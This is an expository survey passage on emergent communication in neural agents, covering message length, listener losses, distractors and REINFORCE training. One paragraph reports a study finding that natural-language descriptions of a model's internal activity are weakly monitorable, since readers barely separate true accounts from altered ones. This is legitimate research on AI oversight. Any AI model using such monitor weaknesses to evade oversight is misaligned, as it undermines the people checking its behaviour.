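Raising the maximum length can help even when the speaker already has more messages than it needs. Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018), in *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, trained an LSTM speaker to describe everyday concepts such as cat, sofa and car. Each concept was a list of 573 yes-or-no attributes, for example whether it has a tail. The speaker saw only the target and had 100 symbols and a stop symbol. The listener chose from five candidates, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The agents trained on 363 concepts, and the researchers kept another 100 for testing:

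| Maximum length | Symbols used | Distinct messages | Success | Success on new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 31 | 92.0% | 74.2% |
| 5 | 17 | 293 | 98.2% | 76.8% |
| 10 | 40 | 355 | 98.5% | 81.6% |

Two positions with 100 possible symbols each allow 10,000 messages, but the speaker used only 31, so each one covered about twelve concepts. This is partial pooling, as in the spinner example, where red and green shared a symbol.

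The reward does little to discourage it. If the 31 messages divided the concepts evenly, a random distractor would share the target's message about 3% of the time. A listener that knew the code perfectly, and guessed whenever several candidates fitted, would still win about 94% of rounds. To do better, the speaker would have to start using a new message for some of the twelve concepts, which the listener would misunderstand at first.

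Lazaridou and colleagues took the idea of allowing longer messages from Skyrms, who suggests that players can escape partial pooling by inventing new signals. Raising the limit from five to ten made almost no difference on the training concepts but added nearly five points on new ones. With a limit of ten, 98% of the speaker's messages for new concepts had not appeared in training. The experiment doesn't show exactly why longer messages helped, because the speakers with higher limits also used more of the 100 symbols.

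### Long messages for common things

People tend to have short words for things they mention often, a pattern called Zipf's law of abbreviation. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, tested whether neural agents would do the same. Their game had 1,000 inputs, each a one-hot vector. The most common input came up in 13% of rounds, the second most common half as often, the third a third as often, and so on. An LSTM speaker sent a message of up to 30 symbols, including the stop symbol, and an LSTM listener read the whole message and had to identify the input.

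The agents gave the most common inputs the longest messages, which is the opposite of what people do. This happened with vocabularies of 5, 10 and 40 symbols. With a vocabulary of 40, messages averaged 29.4 symbols, weighted by frequency, while the shortest possible code would average 2.3. The thousand most common English words average 3.7 letters by the same measure. With a vocabulary of 1,000, nearly all messages reached the maximum length, whether their inputs were common or rare.

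A low initial chance of drawing the stop symbol does not fully explain the long messages. An untrained speaker gives every symbol the same probability, so with 40 symbols it has a one in 40 chance of stopping at each step, and about half its messages run to the limit. With five symbols, an untrained speaker would almost never reach the limit, but the trained speakers still averaged 27 symbols per message.

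Chaabouni and colleagues attributed the length of the messages to the listener instead. They gave 50 untrained listeners several sets of messages and measured how far apart the resulting LSTM states were. The trained speakers' messages produced the most widely separated states, ahead of the shortest possible code and human words. Long messages are therefore easier for an LSTM listener to tell apart even before it has learned anything, and training does not penalize the speaker for sending them. This explains why messages are long better than it explains why common inputs get the longest ones. Perhaps that happens because common inputs take up the most training rounds, which puts their messages under the most pressure to be distinct.

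Adding a penalty of 0.5 per symbol to the loss reduced the weighted average message length from 29.4 to 7.2 and made messages for common inputs shorter than those for rare ones. But training became slower and fewer runs succeeded, especially with higher penalties. *Internal and external pressures on language emergence* (2020) reports a similar effect from a penalty that encourages agents to reuse symbols. It reduced the average message length by 45% from the limit of ten symbols, which every message had reached without the penalty.

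### Lazy speakers and impatient listeners

In *LazImpa*, Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020) examined what these long messages contain. They used the same game with 40 symbols, then replaced each symbol in a message, one at a time, with a random one and checked whether the listener's answer changed. On average, only 3.3 of a message's 29.6 symbols affected the answer, and they came at the very end.

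The researchers then changed both agents. Their "lazy" speaker pays for every symbol, but only once the pair communicates well:

cost per symbol = accuracy^45 / 10

The penalty on message length is about 0.0009 at 90% accuracy, 0.064 at 99% and 0.1 at 100%, so the speaker can try long messages early in training but has to shorten them later.

An "impatient" listener guesses the input after every symbol, and its loss is averaged over all the guesses. Suppose it gives all 1,000 possible inputs equal probability until the last of 30 symbols, when it identifies the right one with certainty. Each of the first 29 guesses has a loss of 6.9, the negative natural logarithm of 1/1,000, so the average is 6.7. If the listener identifies the input with certainty from the third symbol onward, the average is 0.5. The agents therefore get a lower loss when the speaker puts the information early in the message.

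Together, the two changes gave messages about as long as human words:

| | Average length | Average weighted by frequency | Symbols that affect the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agents | 29.6 | 29.91 | 3.33 |
| Lazy speaker, impatient listener | 5.49 | 3.78 | 2.67 |
| Words in four human languages | 5.46 | 3.55 | – |
| Shortest possible code | 2.96 | 2.29 | 1.96 |

Neither change was enough alone. With a lazy speaker and a standard listener, the useful symbols stayed at the end of the message, so shortening it lowered accuracy. Lower accuracy removed the length penalty, so messages stayed close to the limit. The 2019 experiment used a fixed penalty that didn't disappear when accuracy fell, which is probably why it shortened messages even with a standard listener.

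With an impatient listener and no length penalty, common inputs got shorter messages, but the average length settled at around 20 symbols. The loss may be partly responsible. Once the listener is certain, each further symbol adds another correct guess, so padding the end of a message lowers the average loss. This may also be why messages in the combined system still contained, on average, nearly two symbols that the listener didn't need.

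A more recent experiment also found that the speaker's output depends on how the listener reads. In *Factors Influencing the Emergence of Dependency Length Minimization in Neural Agent Simulations*, Zhang, Verhoef and colleagues (2026) taught recurrent agents a miniature language with variable word order, then let them communicate. Human speakers tend to choose orders that keep grammatically linked words close together. The agents developed a consistent preference for such orders only when the listener had to interpret sentences incrementally, as the impatient listener does.

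### Speaking with the listening network

A speaker can produce a message by searching for the one that it would itself understand best, so it doesn't need a separate network for producing messages. This method is called the obverter, and Batali's simulations used it in 1998. Choi, Lazaridou and de Freitas (2018), in *Compositional Obverter Communication Learning from Raw Visual Input*, applied it to pictures of objects in eight colours and five shapes. The speaker and the listener each see a picture, and the listener has to decide whether the two objects have the same colour and shape. Each agent has a recurrent network that reads messages, followed by layers that combine the message with the agent's own picture and output the probability of a match.

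To describe a red box, the speaker runs this listening process on its own picture. It tries each of its five symbols, a to e, and keeps the one that gives the highest probability of a match. If that is a, it next tries aa, ab, ac, ad and ae. It keeps adding symbols until the probability exceeds 0.95 or the message has 20 symbols. The search uses no random sampling, and training adjusts only the agent that is currently listening. The two agents take turns, so training each one as a listener also improves it as a speaker. The threshold also keeps many messages short without an explicit length penalty, because the speaker stops as soon as the probability it computes exceeds 0.95.

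After 16,760 rounds of training, the agents were right 98% of the time. They described a red box as aaaac, a red cylinder as aaac, a red sphere as aac, a red capsule as ac and a red ellipsoid as c, sometimes ending the message in e instead of c. The messages for some other colours were less regular. A blue box and a cyan cylinder got the same message, and the cyan box got twenty a's in a row. When Choi and colleagues allowed more symbols and longer messages, the agents reached high accuracy more easily, but the messages were harder to analyse.

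The method assumes that the partner understands messages the same way the speaker does. This was not always true during training. After 6,940 rounds, the agents were already right 93% of the time, although they had no messages in common for the same kind of object. Each had learned to understand messages that it would not have sent itself. They converged on a largely shared set only later.

The obverter also requires both agents to have the same architecture and do the same task, because the speaker has to simulate the listener. As Choi and colleagues point out, this means it doesn't work for a game where the speaker sees one picture and the listener chooses from several. The speaker in the running example can play this game because it has its own network for producing messages. But an agent with separate networks for speaking and listening might not understand its own messages.

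### Transformer speakers

An LSTM has to store all its information about the input and the earlier symbols in one state. A Transformer can instead access every earlier symbol and every part of the input directly each time it produces a symbol. It computes how relevant each of them is and takes an average weighted by relevance, a mechanism called attention. For example, it could draw mainly on one corner of a photograph for the first symbol and on another for the second.

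Researchers have done little to compare LSTM and Transformer speakers. Ri, Ueda and Naradowsky (2023), in *Emergent Communication with Attention*, trained both, using pictures that each showed two items of clothing. The speaker sent two symbols from a vocabulary of 20, and the listener chose from 15 candidates. Some agents received a single average of the features from all parts of the picture, while others could attend to the parts separately. With both architectures, pairs in which both agents had attention generalised better to new combinations of clothes. This doesn't show an advantage for Transformers, because LSTMs can use attention too. Ri and colleagues decline to compare the architectures because the two differ in several respects.

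*Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (2019) mentions that Transformers and recurrent agents gave similar results in preliminary experiments, but gives no figures. Bhardwaj (2025), in *Interpretable Emergent Language Using Inter-Agent Transformers*, built both the speaker and the listener from Transformers but didn't compare them with recurrent agents. The tasks were also very small. With four inputs and two symbols, the agents learned a complete code, and with ten inputs and three symbols, they represented all but one input correctly. When Bhardwaj greatly enlarged the vocabulary and the maximum message length, only a small portion of the inputs had consistent messages, although accuracy was still rising when training ended.

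The 2019 experiment on message length left open whether Transformers would also send long messages for common inputs. Bhardwaj's results can't settle this, because the listener guessed after every symbol and each wrong guess lowered the score. Under these conditions, LSTMs send short messages too.

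## How the listener turns a message into a choice

The listener receives a ten-symbol message and a set of photographs. Because it can't compare symbols with photographs directly, it converts the message and each photograph into vectors of the same length. It then picks the photograph whose vector is most similar to the message's.

### Pointing by similarity

The listener that Chaabouni and colleagues built works like this:

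1. An LSTM that starts with a state of all zeros reads the symbols in order, each as a ten-number embedding.
2. After the tenth symbol, a trainable layer converts the final state into 256 numbers, the message vector **m**.
3. The frozen ResNet-50 turns each candidate into 2,048 numbers, and another trainable layer converts these into 256 numbers, the photograph's vector **v**.
4. The listener computes the cosine similarity between the message and each photograph. It multiplies the two vectors position by position, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of both vectors: cos(**m**, **v**) = **m** · **v** / (‖**m**‖ ‖**v**‖).
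5. A softmax turns the cosines into probabilities: P(candidate i) = exp(cos(**m**, **v**ᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(cos(**m**, **v**ⱼ)), where the sum runs over all candidates. The listener picks the candidate with the highest probability.

The speaker's LSTM starts from the photograph, while the listener's starts from zeros, so everything it encodes about the target comes from the message. The listener also has its own symbol embeddings, which training must align with how the speaker uses the symbols.

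Many listeners also divide each cosine by a fixed number, the temperature, before the softmax. Dessì and colleagues use 0.1. Suppose the cosines are 0.9 for the red cup, 0.6 for the blue cup and 0.1 for the red shoe, and the red cup is the target. The cross-entropy loss depends heavily on the temperature:

| Temperature | Red cup | Blue cup | Red shoe | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.457 | 0.338 | 0.205 | 0.78 |
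| 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.047 | 0.000 | 0.05 |

The temperature never changes which candidate ranks first, so it doesn't affect the listener's choice, but it does affect what the listener learns from the round. The gradient on each cosine is the candidate's probability minus the probability it should have had, divided by the temperature. At temperature 1, the gradients are −0.54 for the target, 0.34 for the blue cup and 0.21 for the shoe, so training pushes the shoe away more than half as hard as the blue cup, although the shoe matches the message much less closely. At 0.1, they are −0.48, 0.47 and 0.003, so training pushes the blue cup away and barely moves the shoe.

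Chaabouni and colleagues give a formula with no temperature, which is the same as a temperature of 1. With 1,024 candidates, this keeps all the probabilities tiny. Even if the message vector pointed exactly towards the target and away from every distractor, the target would get a probability of only 0.7%. If the distractors were at right angles to the message, the target would get 0.27%, and the loss would be 5.93, compared with 6.93 for blind guessing. The listener can still choose correctly nearly every time, because it only needs the target's cosine to be the largest.

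### The rest of the batch as distractors

The loss in this game is the cross-entropy from the table above, written out for any number of candidates:

loss = −log [ exp(cos(**m**, **v**\_target) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(**m**, **v**ⱼ) / τ) ]

Here τ is the temperature. Researchers call this a contrastive loss, or InfoNCE, because it rewards similarity to the target only relative to the other candidates. *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (2026) uses it to train a single agent as both speaker and listener before the agent is paired with a partner.

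Networks usually train on a batch of examples at a time, so the other photographs in a batch can serve as distractors with almost no extra computation. Chaabouni and colleagues use batches of 1,024 photographs, each of which is the target in one round and can be a distractor in all the others. The speaker produces 1,024 messages, the listener computes 1,024 photograph vectors, and comparing every message with every photograph gives about a million cosines. Dessì and colleagues do the same with the 128 photographs on each graphics processor, so their listener chooses from 128 candidates.

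The drawback of these random distractors is that most look nothing like the target. ImageNet has 1,000 categories of roughly equal size, so if the target is a Chihuahua, another Chihuahua appears in only about 6% of rounds with 64 candidates, about 23% with 256, and about 64% with 1,024.

### Sixteen candidates or a thousand

Chaabouni and colleagues trained pairs with different numbers of candidates, keeping the batch size fixed so that every pair saw the same number of photographs. All the pairs scored above 99.7% when tested with 16 candidates. When tested with 1,024 candidates, the pairs trained on 64, 256 and 1,024 candidates scored 87.4%, 93.3% and 96.1%, respectively.

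A rough calculation shows why the difference is hard to see in the easy test. Suppose the listener has the same small chance of preferring any given distractor to the target. If it wins 87.4% of games against 1,023 distractors, that chance must be about 1 in 7,600. Against 15 distractors, the same listener would win 99.8% of its games. The best pair would win 99.94%, a difference too small to notice. Most earlier experiments used fewer than 20 candidates, so protocols with similar scores in them may have been quite different in quality.

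Harder distractors can partly substitute for more distractors. Bernard and Mickus (2023), in *So many design choices*, trained agents on pictures of solids that varied in colour, shape, size and position, with only two candidates per round. Their listener compares vectors using the dot product, without dividing by their lengths. Bernard and Mickus picked distractors at random in some runs, and in others favoured the kinds that the agents had recently confused with the target. Favouring these distractors raised the average probability on the target from 0.958 to 0.978, or from 0.959 to 0.983 when the visual networks had some prior training.

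The protocol could have a gap despite these scores. Each object had five features with two values each, so a target had 31 possible kinds of distractor, only one of which differed from it in shape alone. If the speaker never mentioned shape, the listener would have to guess only against that kind, and the pair could still average 98.4%. The agents did neglect shape. A simple classifier could recover the colour from a message's symbols at least 96% of the time, but the shape only 53 to 66% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The training set made it easy to neglect shape because its targets and distractors always differed in at least two features.

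In *EmCom-Diffusion*, Omoto and Taniguchi (2026) object to using accuracy to measure what messages contain, because the same listener and messages can get very different scores depending on how many distractors there are and how similar they are to the target.

### Rebuilding the object

The listener in a reconstruction game reads the message in the same way, but its last layer outputs a separate set of scores for each attribute. With three colours and four shapes, it has seven outputs, and it applies one softmax to the first three and another to the last four. The loss in *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (2022) is the average of the cross-entropies for the attributes. If, for a red cup, the listener gives "red" a probability of 0.9 and "cup" 0.5, the two losses are 0.11 and 0.69, and the average is 0.40. The shape contributes most of the loss, even if the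 colour alone would have been enough to identify the object among three candidates.

Researchers often count a round as a success only if the listener gets every attribute right. Gilberti, Storks and Dai (2025) do so in *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication*, using a game with three attributes of 16 values each. A listener that got each attribute right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would succeed in only 86% of rounds.

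If the object is a picture or another list of numbers, the listener can output a list of the same length, and the loss is the squared distance between the two lists. *CtD* (2026) describes a mixed version in which the listener reconstructs the target and then picks the candidate closest to its reconstruction.

Reconstruction and discrimination losses can favour different protocols. Suppose there are four pictures with brightness 1, 2, 9 and 10, and the speaker has only two messages. One code uses A for the two dark pictures and B for the two bright ones. Another uses A for 1 and 9, and B for 2 and 10. In a reconstruction game, the listener's best answer to a message is the average brightness of the pictures that share it. It answers 1.5 or 9.5 with the first code, for a squared error of 0.25, and 5 or 6 with the second, for a squared error of 16. In a discrimination game with one random distractor,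 the codes are equally good. With either code, the distractor shares the target's message one time in three, and the listener then has to guess, so the agents win five games in six.

Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, proved a general version of this. If the listener can learn any rule and the distractors are random, the best possible discrimination loss for a code depends only on how often the speaker uses each message. It doesn't matter which objects share a message, so a speaker could divide the objects evenly among the messages at random and still be optimal. But in a reconstruction game, an optimal code has to group similar objects, provided the speaker can produce at least one code that does.

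Real listeners can't learn just any rule, and a network that compares vectors will probably find it easier to treat similar pictures alike. Ben Zion and colleagues therefore also trained agents on pictures of coloured shapes, using messages with 10 symbols and four positions. They measured how much the pictures that shared a message varied, compared with random groups of the same sizes. The variation was 48% lower than in the random groups after reconstruction training, and 18% lower after discrimination training. So the messages in the discrimination game grouped similar pictures, but only weakly. Discrimination should also reward the use of as many messages as possible, but contrary to this prediction, agents trained on it used fewer than agents trained on reconstruction. They used 252 compared with 307 on the shapes, and 402 compared with 2,524 on handwritten digits.

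A message that lets the listener reconstruct the object perfectly is also enough to pick it out from other candidates, but a message that gives an imperfect reconstruction may not be. On the coloured shapes, Ben Zion and colleagues had listeners trained to reconstruct the object choose the candidate closest to their output. These listeners found the target among 41 candidates 31.6% of the time, while listeners trained to discriminate found it 62.0% of the time. On the digits, the reconstruction listeners did better, with 88.0% against 78.8%. A loss based on distance gives only a small penalty for leaving out a detail that barely changes the distance, even if that detail is the only difference between two candidates.

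*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) found a similar weakness in a system that resembles a reconstruction game but doesn't start from scratch. One language model describes another model's internal activity in English, and a third network has to rebuild that activity from the description. Denamganaï tested the descriptions by having several automatic readers match them to short accounts of the conversation the model had been processing. For one of the two models tested, the readers closed 58 to 74% of the gap between chance and perfect ranking when the wrong accounts came from other conversations. When the wrong accounts were altered versions of the true one, a language model reading the descriptions closed only 12% of the gap. It closed at least 92% when it read the conversation itself.

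A message can contain enough information for the listener to choose the right candidate but too little to reconstruct it. Chaabouni and colleagues took speakers trained to tell celebrity faces apart, kept their messages fixed, and trained a new network to draw the face from the message. The drawings were blurry because the best the network could do was draw the average of all the faces that shared a message. Hair colour and gender mostly came through, but the direction of the face, skin tone and age were mostly lost. Training speakers with 1,024 candidates instead of 16 raised accuracy in the game from 74.5% to 89.0% but reduced the drawing error by only 4%. This error was measured in pixels, which is crude because details such as glasses cover few of them. Messages from the game with 1,024 candidates did seem to contain more information about glasses and hats.

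Omoto and Taniguchi compared embeddings of the original and redrawn pictures instead of measuring pixel error. They adapted a pretrained image generator to draw everyday scenes from eight-symbol messages. The average similarity was 0.25 for these messages, 0.02 for random symbols and 0.44 for human captions. The captions had an advantage because the generator already worked with English.

### Listeners that build a tree

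An LSTM reads a message from left to right, whereas linguists usually describe sentences as trees, in which neighbouring words form phrases and phrases form larger phrases. In *Emergent Communication with Stack-Based Agents*, Kato, Ueda and colleagues (2024) built a listener that can form such trees using a stack of vectors and two actions. "Shift" puts the next symbol on top of the stack, and "reduce" merges the top two vectors into one. For the sentence "a young man sleeps", the listener could shift three times, reduce to join "young" and "man", reduce again to add "a", shift "sleeps", and reduce once more. This produces the tree ((a (young man)) sleeps), and the one vector left on the stack represents the whole message.

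A small LSTM takes the top of the stack and the next symbol as input and outputs the probability of each action. The listener isn't given the correct tree, so it learns by trying actions and seeing how well it then reconstructs the object. Kato and colleagues compared this listener with three others that each always built the same kind of tree. One merged from the left, much like an ordinary LSTM, one merged from the right, and one built the most balanced tree possible. A fourth chose its actions at random, even in testing.

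The agents described each of 4,096 objects with up to eight symbols from a vocabulary of four. Learning the tree gave no clear advantage when the objects had two attributes with 64 values each. It beat the three fixed kinds of tree when the objects had six attributes with four values each, possibly because there were more separate pieces of meaning to combine. But the learned trees were almost sequential. In the six-attribute game, messages averaged 7.3 symbols and the trees were 6.0 levels deep. A purely sequential tree would have 6.3 levels, and a balanced tree for eight symbols has three.

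The random listener did better than the one that learned its trees. Kato and colleagues suggest that lists of attributes are so simple that the listener can almost ignore the order of the symbols. Bernard and Mickus give the example of recognising a blue cube from "cube a there blue is". They shuffled the symbols in their agents' messages and found that the probability the listener gave the target stayed at about 90% of its original value. With two candidates, though, a listener that learned nothing from the shuffled message would still keep about half of the original value.

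Symbol order must matter in the game with 4,096 objects. If order doesn't count, four symbols can form at most 495 different collections of up to eight, so a listener that ignored it completely could identify no more than 12% of the objects. Random trees still preserve information about order, because each merge joins two neighbours and treats the left one differently from the right, and the small LSTM that follows the stack feeds into every merge. Random trees may also help because the speaker has no information about which tree the listener will build, so it has to produce messages that work with many of them. Randomly cropping and recolouring photographs had a comparable effect on what agents learned to recognise.

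Kato, Ueda and Miyao (2025), in *Why Are Parsing Actions for Understanding Message Hierarchies Not Random?*, tested two explanations. Their listener can partially push a vector onto its stack or partially remove one, so ordinary gradients can train it. In the first experiment, the speaker described strings of correctly nested brackets instead of attributes. With one type of bracket, the listener only needs to count how many are open. With four or nine types, it also has to recover which type was opened when, and random branching tended to do worse than the other methods. This supports the idea that the earlier objects were too simple.

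The second experiment returned to attributes and added a penalty for messages whose symbols are hard to predict from the ones before. People read predictable words more easily, and Kato and colleagues thought the lack of this pressure might have favoured the random listener. The random listener still tended to be the most accurate. But as its partner's messages for familiar objects became more predictable, those for new objects became less predictable, which didn't happen with the other listeners. Kato and colleagues argue that this would make random parsing too much effort for people. Reading a surprising message takes a neural listener no extra effort, so the result doesn't explain why random branching works so well for networks.

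## Training by reward when the message is discrete

The listener can learn by gradient descent on its own loss, because every step from the symbol embeddings to the candidates' probabilities is differentiable. The gradient can't pass back to the speaker's weights, because the speaker samples its message at random.

### Where the gradient stops

Suppose the speaker gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4. A computer can choose the message by picking a random number between 0 and 1, then sending A if the number is below 0.6 and B otherwise. If the number is 0.3, the speaker sends A. Raising A's probability to 0.61 doesn't change the message, so the listener's loss stays the same and the gradient is zero. If the number is 0.605, the same small change replaces B with A and the loss jumps. For any one random number, the loss stays constant as A's probability changes, except for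 a sudden step where the probability passes that number.

The average reward over many draws changes smoothly with the speaker's scores. If message A gets a reward of 0 and message B gets 1, the average reward is B's probability, which rises a little when B's score rises a little. REINFORCE, a training rule that Ronald Williams published in 1992, estimates the gradient of this average.

### From rewards to a gradient

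Let π(m) be the probability that the speaker sends message m, and R(m) the reward that follows. The average reward is

J = Σ π(m) R(m)

where the sum runs over all messages. For a fixed listener, the speaker's weights affect only the probabilities, so

∇J = Σ R(m) ∇π(m)

The gradient of a logarithm is ∇log π(m) = ∇π(m) / π(m). Replacing ∇π(m) with π(m) ∇log π(m) gives

∇J = Σ π(m) R(m) ∇log π(m)

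The gradient of the expected reward is the average of R(m) ∇log π(m) over the messages the speaker sends. The speaker can therefore send one message, observe the reward and use R(m) ∇log π(m) to estimate the gradient, without any information about how the listener made its choice.

In the example, the true gradient on B's score is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. For a softmax, the gradient of the log-probability on B's score is 0.6 if the speaker draws B (one minus B's probability) and −0.4 if it draws A. Multiplying by the reward gives the estimates in the fourth column:

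| Symbol drawn | Probability | Reward | Estimate | Estimate with a baseline of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Mean | | | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Variance | | | 0.0864 | 0.0096 |

The estimates are right on average, but no single one is close to 0.24. The last column shows the first remedy, subtracting a baseline from the reward. With a baseline of 0.4, the speaker also learns from failures. When A brings less reward than expected, B becomes more likely. The mean stays the same because the probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0, even when multiplied by a fixed baseline. The variance falls to a ninth, so the speaker needs only a ninth as many rounds for an equally precise estimate.

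In their experiment on message length, Chaabouni and colleagues used a running mean as the baseline. The speaker in the running example instead learns its baseline with its value head. Suppose the pair wins 90% of rounds with one photograph and 30% with another. With a common baseline of 0.6, a success with the easy photograph would count for 0.4, although the pair usually wins with it. A learned baseline of 0.9 for that photograph reduces this to 0.1.

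The probability of a ten-symbol message is the product of its symbols' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per symbol. Chaabouni and colleagues therefore train the speaker with two losses, each summed over the ten positions:

value loss = Σ (R − vₜ)²

policy loss = −Σ (R − vₜ) log π(wₜ)

Here wₜ is the symbol at position t, and vₜ is the reward the value head predicts before the speaker draws that symbol. In the policy loss, training treats R − vₜ as a fixed number, so the speaker can't lower this loss by distorting its predictions.

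All ten symbols share one reward. If nine of them help the listener and one misleads it slightly, a success makes all ten more likely, and it takes many rounds for the misleading symbol to become less likely than the helpful ones. Partly for this reason, researchers looked for alternatives. *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (2017) reports much faster training with a differentiable approximation.

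### Neither agent can start alone

The derivation assumed a fixed listener, but the listener starts by guessing and changes throughout training. *Learning Translations* (2024) describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which a message can't earn a reward until the listener knows how to use it.

The coin game shows how weak the learning signal is at first. Suppose the speaker sends A on heads with probability ½ + s, and B on tails with the same probability. The listener calls heads on A, and tails on B, with probability ½ + l. The pair then wins a fraction ½ + 2sl of its rounds. The gradient of this win rate is 2l for the speaker and 2s for the listener, so each agent's gradient depends on how much the other has already learned. If s and l are both 0.01, the pair wins 50.02% of rounds and both gradients are 0.02. Once s reaches 0.3, the listener's gradient is 0.6.

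With a fair coin, a small accidental habit in both agents can at least grow. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) point out in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that this fails in tasks where the listener has a single best action without any message, because it should then ignore messages that are close to random. With the coin that lands heads nine times in ten, a listener that always calls heads does better by calling tails on B only if the speaker chooses the right symbol more than 90% of the time. Until then, the speaker has no reason to choose carefully. Game theorists call the result a babbling equilibrium, which *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) equates with a channel the agents ignore.

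Even when both agents make progress, each has to keep adapting to changes in the other. If the speaker changes its message for the red cup, the listener has to unlearn the old one, and until it does, the new message looks like a mistake. Lazaridou and Baroni call this the joint exploration problem.

Bogin, Geva and Berant (2018), in *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers*, measured how much an unsettled code hinders learning. Their speaker sees a goal, such as collecting two yellow blocks, and sends one message. The listener must then carry out the goal by moving around a small grid. The researchers trained some pairs with a standard reward-based method. In another condition, they gave every goal a fixed, random but unambiguous message, so only the listener had to learn. They also built a speaker that picks the message whose embedding is closest to its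 embedding of the goal, which makes it consistent from the start. Rewards then move the message's embedding closer to the goal's or further away.

| Goals | Both agents trained by reward | Fixed random code | Consistent speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 colours | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 colours, 1 to 3 blocks | 26% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 colours, 1 to 3 blocks, 3 kinds of mission | 5% | 22% | 93% |

The second row shows that the listener could learn the task when the code was fixed. But with a fixed code, the agents also didn't have to invent distinct messages. When Bogin and colleagues left their consistent speaker untrained, success in this task was only 28%, so consistency alone doesn't solve the problem. The last row suggests that a code without any structure also becomes hard to learn as the tasks get more complex.

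### Stuck on a mediocre code

Agents that have started to communicate may stop improving too early, as with partial pooling in the spinner example. Suppose the speaker sends A for both red and green and either B or C for blue, and the listener guesses red or green at random when it receives A.

C could stand for green instead, but both agents would have to change at about the same time. If the speaker alone tries sending C for green, the listener guesses blue and the round earns no reward, whereas A would have succeeded half the time. REINFORCE therefore makes the speaker less likely to send C for green. The listener doesn't gain by guessing green on C either, because the speaker has so far used C for blue.

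Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès proved in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (2011) that learners who add balls to urns can settle permanently on such a code, even though their expected payoff rises on average as they learn. Every code has a chance of becoming permanent if it uses all states and symbols and never links a state that has several symbols to a symbol that has several states. The spinner code meets this condition. *How signaling conventions are established* (2021) reports simulations in which about 9% of runs failed to reach a perfect code with three states, 21% with four and 59% with eight.

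Some other learning rules avoid the trap. An urn keeps every ball, so old successes still affect later choices. *The efficacy of human learning in Lewis Skyrms signaling games* (2021) contrasts this with learners that repeat what worked last time and switch after a failure. These learners typically reach a perfect code quickly. Shearer, in *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence*, proved that a rule built from a series of yes-or-no decisions always reaches an optimal code when there are as many signals as states. It is unclear how much these rules help neural agents, which can't keep a separate record for each of a million photographs.

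Neural agents can pool too, as the speaker with 31 messages for 363 concepts did. In *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026) found that several gradient learners in small games usually settled on equilibria in which any change would make a player worse off, including some where every state produces the same signal. But in their games, the choice of signal can itself raise or lower payoffs. In Lewis's games, a pooling speaker loses nothing by switching symbols, so the finding doesn't carry over directly.

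### Exploration and its price

A speaker that becomes certain too soon may never discover a better symbol. If B's probability falls to 0.01, the speaker tries it once in a hundred rounds, and the true gradient on its score shrinks from 0.24 to 0.0099. Researchers therefore often add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the speaker's choice is:

entropy = −Σ π(w) log π(w)

For two symbols, the entropy is 0.69 if they are equally likely, 0.67 if their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.06 if they are 0.99 and 0.01. In the running example, the entropy bonus has a weight of 0.0001, so with 20 symbols and ten positions it can add at most 0.003, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct choice.

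The bonus can also do harm. Eccles and colleagues note that it pushes the speaker towards random symbols, which the listener should ignore. Bogin and colleagues instead made their agents' choices less random. This raised success from 26% to 42% in the task with eight colours and up to three blocks, but lowered it from 91% to 74% in a simple picture-matching game.

Eccles and colleagues designed a more specific bonus. It rewards the speaker for using all its symbols about equally often overall, and for keeping the randomness of its choice in any one situation near a set level, typically half the maximum. A speaker that sends random symbols regardless of what it sees no longer gets the full bonus. A second bonus rewards the listener for acting differently when it receives a message than when it doesn't.

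Both bonuses are meant to give the other agent something to learn from. Neither favours a useful code, and most ways of earning them don't help with the task. The bonuses still made learning easier in a game where each agent saw a handwritten digit and the listener had to give the sum. Eccles and colleagues also observed that agents often failed to use the channel at all, but that once they began to use it meaningfully, they could find at least a locally optimal code.

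### Labels for the listener

Another remedy is to tell the listener the right answer after each round. Chaabouni and colleagues do this in the running example, where the listener is trained by backpropagation on its cross-entropy loss and only the speaker relies on rewards. At the start, a listener guessing among 1,024 candidates is right about once in a batch of 1,024 rounds. If it were trained only on rewards, it would learn little from each of the other 1,023 rounds except that the candidate it chose was wrong. With labels, it learns the correct candidate in every round.

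The speaker can also benefit from a less coarse reward. In the experiment on message length, it learned from the listener's loss instead of success or failure. A message that raises the target's probability from 1% to 20% lowers that loss from 4.6 to 1.6, so the speaker gets credit for it even if the listener still chooses wrongly.

### Slowing the speaker down

Labels help the listener keep up with the speaker, but the speaker can still change its code too fast. Chaabouni and colleagues therefore added a penalty for moving away from a running average of the speaker's own policy. They keep a second copy of the speaker's weights and, after every training step, move it 1% of the way towards the current weights. At each position in the message, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the current policy π and the policy π̄ of the averaged copy:

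KL = Σ π(w) log [π(w) / π̄(w)]

Suppose the averaged copy gives A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the speaker has moved to 0.7 and 0.3, the divergence is 0.02. If it has moved to 0.95 and 0.05, the change is 3.5 times as large, but the divergence is 0.33, about 15 times as large. Sudden jumps are therefore penalised heavily, but the speaker can still change by any amount over time because the average follows it. Unlike the entropy bonus, the penalty doesn't pull the speaker towards random messages.

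The speaker's full loss is

loss = value loss + policy loss − 0.0001 × entropy + 0.5 × KL

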